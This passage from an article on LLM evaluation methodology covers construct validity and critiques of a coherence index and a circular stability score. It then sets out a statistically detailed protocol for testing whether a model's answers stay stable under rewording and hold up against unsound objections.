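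The checked proofs also can't show how reliable the unchecked ones are, because proofs that pass are right almost by definition and may have been easier to formalise. How often attempts to formalise a manuscript uncovered a real mistake would be a better guide.

Other fields have weaker checks of the same kind. Anyone can time a program to see whether a compiler setting made it faster, regardless of the model's explanation. Software tests catch errors only in the cases they cover. A reader of a legal memo can check whether each cited case supports the point, but no program can verify the whole argument.

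## What would a fair test of the two claims look like?

A proof checker is convincing because it tests the property that matters, whether each step follows. Scores for stability and coherence are less direct. They count how often a model changes its answer, contradicts itself or uses certain words, so they need evidence that these counts reflect stability or coherence.

### Reliability and validity

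A measure is reliable if it gives nearly the same result when someone measures the same thing again. Construct validity, which means that a measure captures the property it is meant to capture, is harder to achieve. A bathroom scale measures weight reliably, but height and weight are correlated strongly enough that someone testing the scale carelessly might also accept it as a measure of height, which it measures badly.

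Two checks help to catch this. A score should agree with other measures of the same property (convergent validity), and it shouldn't agree too closely with measures of different properties (discriminant validity). For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, 32.4% included a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review recommends, among other things, that benchmarks measure only the phenomenon they target. For example, a reasoning test that requires answers in a strict format also tests whether a model can follow format instructions.

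Discriminant validity is especially difficult to establish with language models because larger models do better at almost everything. Kearns (2026) found in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a standard statistical method for extracting "capabilities" from benchmark scores mostly recovered model size. Scores on two tests can therefore correlate across a range of models even when the tests measure largely different things.

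Philosophers also disagree about what validity requires. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three views. For Denny Borsboom, the property being tested has to exist and cause the scores. For Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, the evidence has to support the conclusions people draw from the scores. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl define a property by its expected relations to other properties, and a valid test has to show those relations. Freiesleben prefers this last view for language models because it doesn't require proof that a model has an inner attribute such as reasoning.

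It suits epistemic stability for the same reason, provided that the expected relations are specific. The prediction that more stable models are better models is too general, because the same would be true of nearly any property that improves with size. A better prediction is that, within a single model, the questions on which rewording flips the verdict are also the ones on which a baseless objection flips it. Size can't explain that pattern, because the model's size is the same for every question.

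### The ICOER index

Matuchaki (2026), in *Recursive Coupling in AI-Human Informational Systems*, tries to measure emergent coherence directly with an index. This unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher is unusually open, and includes the code, the parameters and the full list of marker words. Matuchaki also reports that the index originally gave its highest score to the text "the the the…", and explains the fix.

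The Informational Coherence Index (ICOER) of a text is

ICOER = exp( −(S − 4.1)² / (2 × 0.2²) ) × exp(−0.01 S) × R

S is the entropy of the text's characters, which is low if a few characters dominate and high if all are about equally common. Ordinary English prose has an S of about 4.1, so the first factor is close to 1 for prose and falls quickly on either side. The second factor barely matters. R combines three features of the text:

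R = 0.4 × (density of marker words) + 0.3 × (vocabulary score) + 0.3 × (regularity of sentence lengths)

The marker words include "therefore", "hypothesis" and "result". The vocabulary score depends on the ratio of different words to total words. One of Matuchaki's sample texts has S = 4.196 and R = 0.695, which gives 0.89 × 0.96 × 0.695, or 0.59.

None of these quantities depends on the order of the words. For example, shuffling the words of "The experiment was small. Therefore the result is uncertain." could produce "Result the is uncertain. The small experiment therefore was." Both texts have the same characters, marker words, vocabulary and sentence lengths in words, so the index gives them the same score. But a measure of coherence has to distinguish a text from its own words in random order. Matuchaki comes close to this diagnosis when he calls the index primarily a filter on entropy.

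The main experiment had four models take turns summarising, expanding and recomposing a text 40 times. The first version of *Recursive Coupling in AI-Human Informational Systems*, posted two weeks earlier, had predicted that coherent text would hold up better under real models than under simple string operations. It did, keeping 67.6% of its score under the models and 2.4% under the string operations. But the theory also ruled out coherence arising from noise, and the score of a text of random characters rose from 0.029 to 0.341. One of the two coherent texts ended lower, at 0.306.

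One would expect this if the models turned the random characters into ordinary prose. That prose may have been coherent, in which case the score was accurate. But the index never compares a rewritten text with its source, so a score that stays high doesn't show that any of the original content survived.

The original criterion required coherent text to score at least three times as high as noise throughout the rewriting, but the ratio was 1.9. Matuchaki reports the failure and adopts a new criterion that allows for the models' tendency to produce prose, and the results pass it. He argues that the change reflects a real insight about models. He may be right, but testing the new criterion would require a new run, because he based it on the results of this one.

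In other cases the result follows from the formula alone. Karimov and Alekberli (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Framework for Stability Analysis of Large Language Models*, compare a simple stability score, U − S, with a new one, U − S/(1 + B). Here U is task performance, S is the disorder in the test scenario, and B is a positive number based on the consistency and self-correction of the model's output. The new score was higher in all 80 cases, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸. But dividing a positive S by more than 1 always makes it smaller, so the new score would be higher whatever the data. Karimov and Alekberli warn that such results are partly true by construction and should count only as consistency checks.

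### Two definitions that could fail

The definitions below are one proposal among many possible ones. "Emergent" here means arising during an interaction.

| | Epistemic stability | Emergent coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One version of a model, at fixed settings, on a stated kind of yes-or-no question | The same, on subjects the conversation hasn't touched |
| What changes | Wording, earlier chat, unsound objections, sound corrections | A long conversation, or unrelated text of the same length, before the question |
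| Score | Flip rates above their baselines, and the share of sound corrections accepted | Fall in contradictions minus twice the rise in accuracy |
| Threshold | Rewording and earlier chat each add at most 2 percentage points; unsound objections add at most 10; the model accepts at least 80% of sound corrections | At least 5 percentage points |
| Refuting result | The 95% interval for any one of these lies entirely on the wrong side of its limit | The 95% interval lies entirely below 5 |

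A claim succeeds only if every interval lies entirely on the right side of its limit. If an interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive. The limits are judgement calls. For instance, a medical application might need a much lower limit for unsound objections.

Including sound corrections makes the definition of stability two-sided. The definition of coherence needs more explanation, because a model that becomes more accurate will contradict itself less anyway.

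Suppose a model is asked about each claim in one session and about its negation in another. If the two answers contradict each other, exactly one is wrong. Correcting it removes the contradiction but changes only one of the pair's two answers, so a 3-point rise in accuracy can account for a fall in contradictions of at most 6 points. If contradictions fell from 30% to 20% of pairs while accuracy rose from 70% to 73%, the remaining 4 points of the fall would need another explanation.

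Both answers were wrong in 15% of pairs before the conversation and 17% afterwards. The surplus is always twice the rise in the share of pairs that are wrong in a consistent way, so this 2-point rise produces the 4-point surplus. On questions with a known answer, a model that becomes more coherent than its accuracy explains is making more errors that agree with each other. This test is strict, but a looser one might count better knowledge as coherence.

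The fall in contradictions must also be larger than the fall in the rerun baseline. Otherwise, the conversation might only have made the model's answers less random, which would reduce contradictions without relating the answers to each other.

### A protocol with 10,000 answers

A test of the stability claim could use 200 short, newly written dossiers, each with a yes-or-no question whose answer follows by calculation. This avoids disputes over the correct answers, and the model can't have memorised them. In an easy example, a parcel leaves the warehouse on the evening of 3 May, delivery takes four days, and the question is whether it arrives by the 8 May deadline. The real questions should be harder, so that the model gets about 70% of them right. If it made almost no mistakes, there would be too few to study how they relate to one another.

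Each question has 5 wordings. Romanou and colleagues count a change of wording as harmless if it leaves the right answer the same and removes no information needed to reach it. People should check each wording against that rule. Each wording goes into 2 sessions, one empty and one that begins with a saved chat about something else. Each combination of wording and session gets 5 runs, each in its own copy of the session. With 200 questions, this gives 200 × 5 × 2 × 5 = 10,000 answers.

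The challenges come afterwards. In separate copies, the user makes a sound correction, makes an unsound one, or simply asks again. The two corrections should look alike:

- **Sound:** "The carrier's log shows that it left on 5 May, not 3 May, so I think you're wrong."
- **Unsound:** "The carrier's log shows that it left in the morning, not the evening, so I think you're wrong."

The first message moves the arrival to 9 May, which reverses the answer, and the second changes nothing. A model can't do well on both just by responding to how factual the message sounds. With 5 runs each, this adds 3,000 conversations. The test counts only conversations in which the model's first answer was right, because otherwise a sound correction could lead it to the right answer for the wrong reason.

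### Why 10,000 answers aren't 10,000 pieces of evidence

Fifty of the answers concern the same parcel. If the question is easy, nearly all fifty will be right, and the other forty-nine will add little information to the first. Researchers can see how much they add by dividing the variance of the scores (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) among its sources.

They first estimate the variance between runs. If a share p of a prompt's five runs is right, the estimate for that prompt is p(1 − p) × 5/4, and they average these estimates over all 2,000 prompts. Next they measure how much the averages for different wordings of a question vary, and subtract the variance that run noise alone would produce. They do the same for sessions and then for questions. In practice, a standard statistical program estimates all these variances together. The figures below are invented and assume a model that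 is right 70% of the time.

| Source | Variance of one answer | Number averaged over | Variance of the overall average, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.120 | 200 | 600 |
| Wording, within a question | 0.025 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Session, within a question | 0.005 | 400 | 12.5 |
| Run | 0.060 | 10,000 | 6 |
| Total | 0.210 | | 643.5 |

The standard error is the square root of 0.0006435, or 0.025, so the 95% interval for accuracy is 70% ± 5.0 points. Treating all the answers as independent would give ± 0.9 points, which is too narrow, because the 10,000 answers give only about as much precision as 326 independent ones. Two sessions are too few to show how much sessions vary in general, so any shift that a session causes across all the questions should be reported separately.

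The interval also depends on whether the researchers want to measure accuracy on only these 200 questions or on similar questions in general. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". For benchmark accuracy, the first row doesn't apply and the interval shrinks to ± 1.3 points. The stability claim is about a kind of question, so it needs the wider interval.

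Real data show the same problem. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems, under two prompts, for a total of 15,840 runs. About 80% of the time, a model passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. The median correlation ρ between runs of the same problem was 0.744. With R runs per problem, treating the runs as independent makes the variance too small by a factor of

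1 + (R − 1)ρ

This is 3.98 for five runs, so the interval is about half as wide as it should be. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to separate. Unlimited reruns would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%. These figures are for a temperature of 0.3, and reruns would matter more at a higher temperature.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, seems to disagree and finds that averaging over runs can greatly increase a test's power. But Wang compares two models on the same questions. Hard questions are hard for both models, so much of the variation between questions cancels out, and run noise makes up more of the remaining variation. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between two typical models fell from 11 points to between 2 and 4 when Wang paired the questions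 and averaged the runs. The stability test also compares conditions on the same question, so it benefits more from repeated runs than a plain accuracy score does.

The test still doesn't need five runs. With 500 questions and 2 runs, the same 10,000 answers would measure an accuracy of 70% to within 3.2 points. Two runs are the minimum, because a single run can't show how much of the variation is noise.

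### From variances to a verdict

The flip rates can be calculated from the variances. For scores of 0 and 1, the chance that two answers differ is twice the variance between them. A run variance of 0.060 therefore gives a baseline flip rate of 12% for reruns. Rewording, with a variance of 0.025, adds 5 points, and the saved chat adds 1 point.

A wording variance of 0.025 would arise if one of the five wordings reversed the verdict on 25 of the questions and rewording had no effect on the other 175. Researchers can calculate the excess for each question and use its spread across questions to get the interval, which here runs from about 3 to 7 points. The whole interval is above the limit of 2, so this imaginary model isn't epistemically stable on these questions, however well it handles the challenges.

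The challenge results are less precise because only about 140 first answers are right. If the model accepts 90% of the sound corrections, and each question gives the same result in every run, the interval is 90% ± 5 points, which is entirely above the 80% limit.

Testing coherence requires more data. If the earlier surplus of 4 points came from 8 questions on which the pair became consistently wrong and 4 on which it stopped being so, the interval is 4 ± 6.8 points, which is too wide to show whether the surplus is real. Narrowing it to ± 4 would take nearly 600 questions, and the result would still describe only one conversation. A general claim about long conversations requires many of them, with different users, and an interval that reflects how much the results vary between conversations.

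### Controls

| Control | What to do | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Send every prompt again unchanged | Mistaking random variation for an effect |
| Shuffled text | Repeat the coherence test with the words of the earlier conversation in random order | Crediting the conversation with an effect of its vocabulary or length |
| Fresh session | Continue the same transcript in a new session | Memory features or hidden instructions |
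| Blinded grading | Hide from the graders which condition an answer came from | Graders who see what they expect |
| Human baseline | Give the same questions to people | Faulty questions and unreasonable thresholds |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Publish the limits and the analysis before collecting answers | Criteria chosen to fit the results |

The test uses a yes-or-no answer partly to avoid grading, because a program can read it. When a language model judges free text instead, the choice of judge can affect the score more than anything else. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score on a safety benchmark. Disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%, and the wording of the prompt for less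 than 0.5%. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that differences in how generously judges scored a test of chat ability made up over 94% of the variance in the usual set-up. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same set of calls, and on average only 34.4% of the variation in their scores came from differences between the calls.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a judge that favours a particular system does so on every question, so only adding more judges, rather than more questions, can average out that bias. A study that needs free-text answers should therefore use several graders and report how far they disagree. Blinding the graders helps with a different problem, which is that a grader who knows an answer followed a long conversation may be more inclined to find it coherent.

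Testing people is useful here mainly for checking the materials. If people also disagree about one wording of a question, the wording is probably at fault. How often they accept sound and unsound corrections would show whether limits of 80% and 10 points are reasonable. Because people remember their earlier answers, each wording should go to different people, with enough people per wording to estimate how much their answers vary.

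Fixing the thresholds in advance matters because such a study involves many small choices, such as which model to use as judge, how to phrase the prompt and how to count refusals. Messing cites work by Baumann and colleagues in which choosing the model and prompt to get a desired result could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects. Honest researchers can also skew their results if they make these choices after seeing the answers. If the results suggest a better criterion, as they did with ICOER, the researchers can test it on a second set of questions reserved for that purpose.
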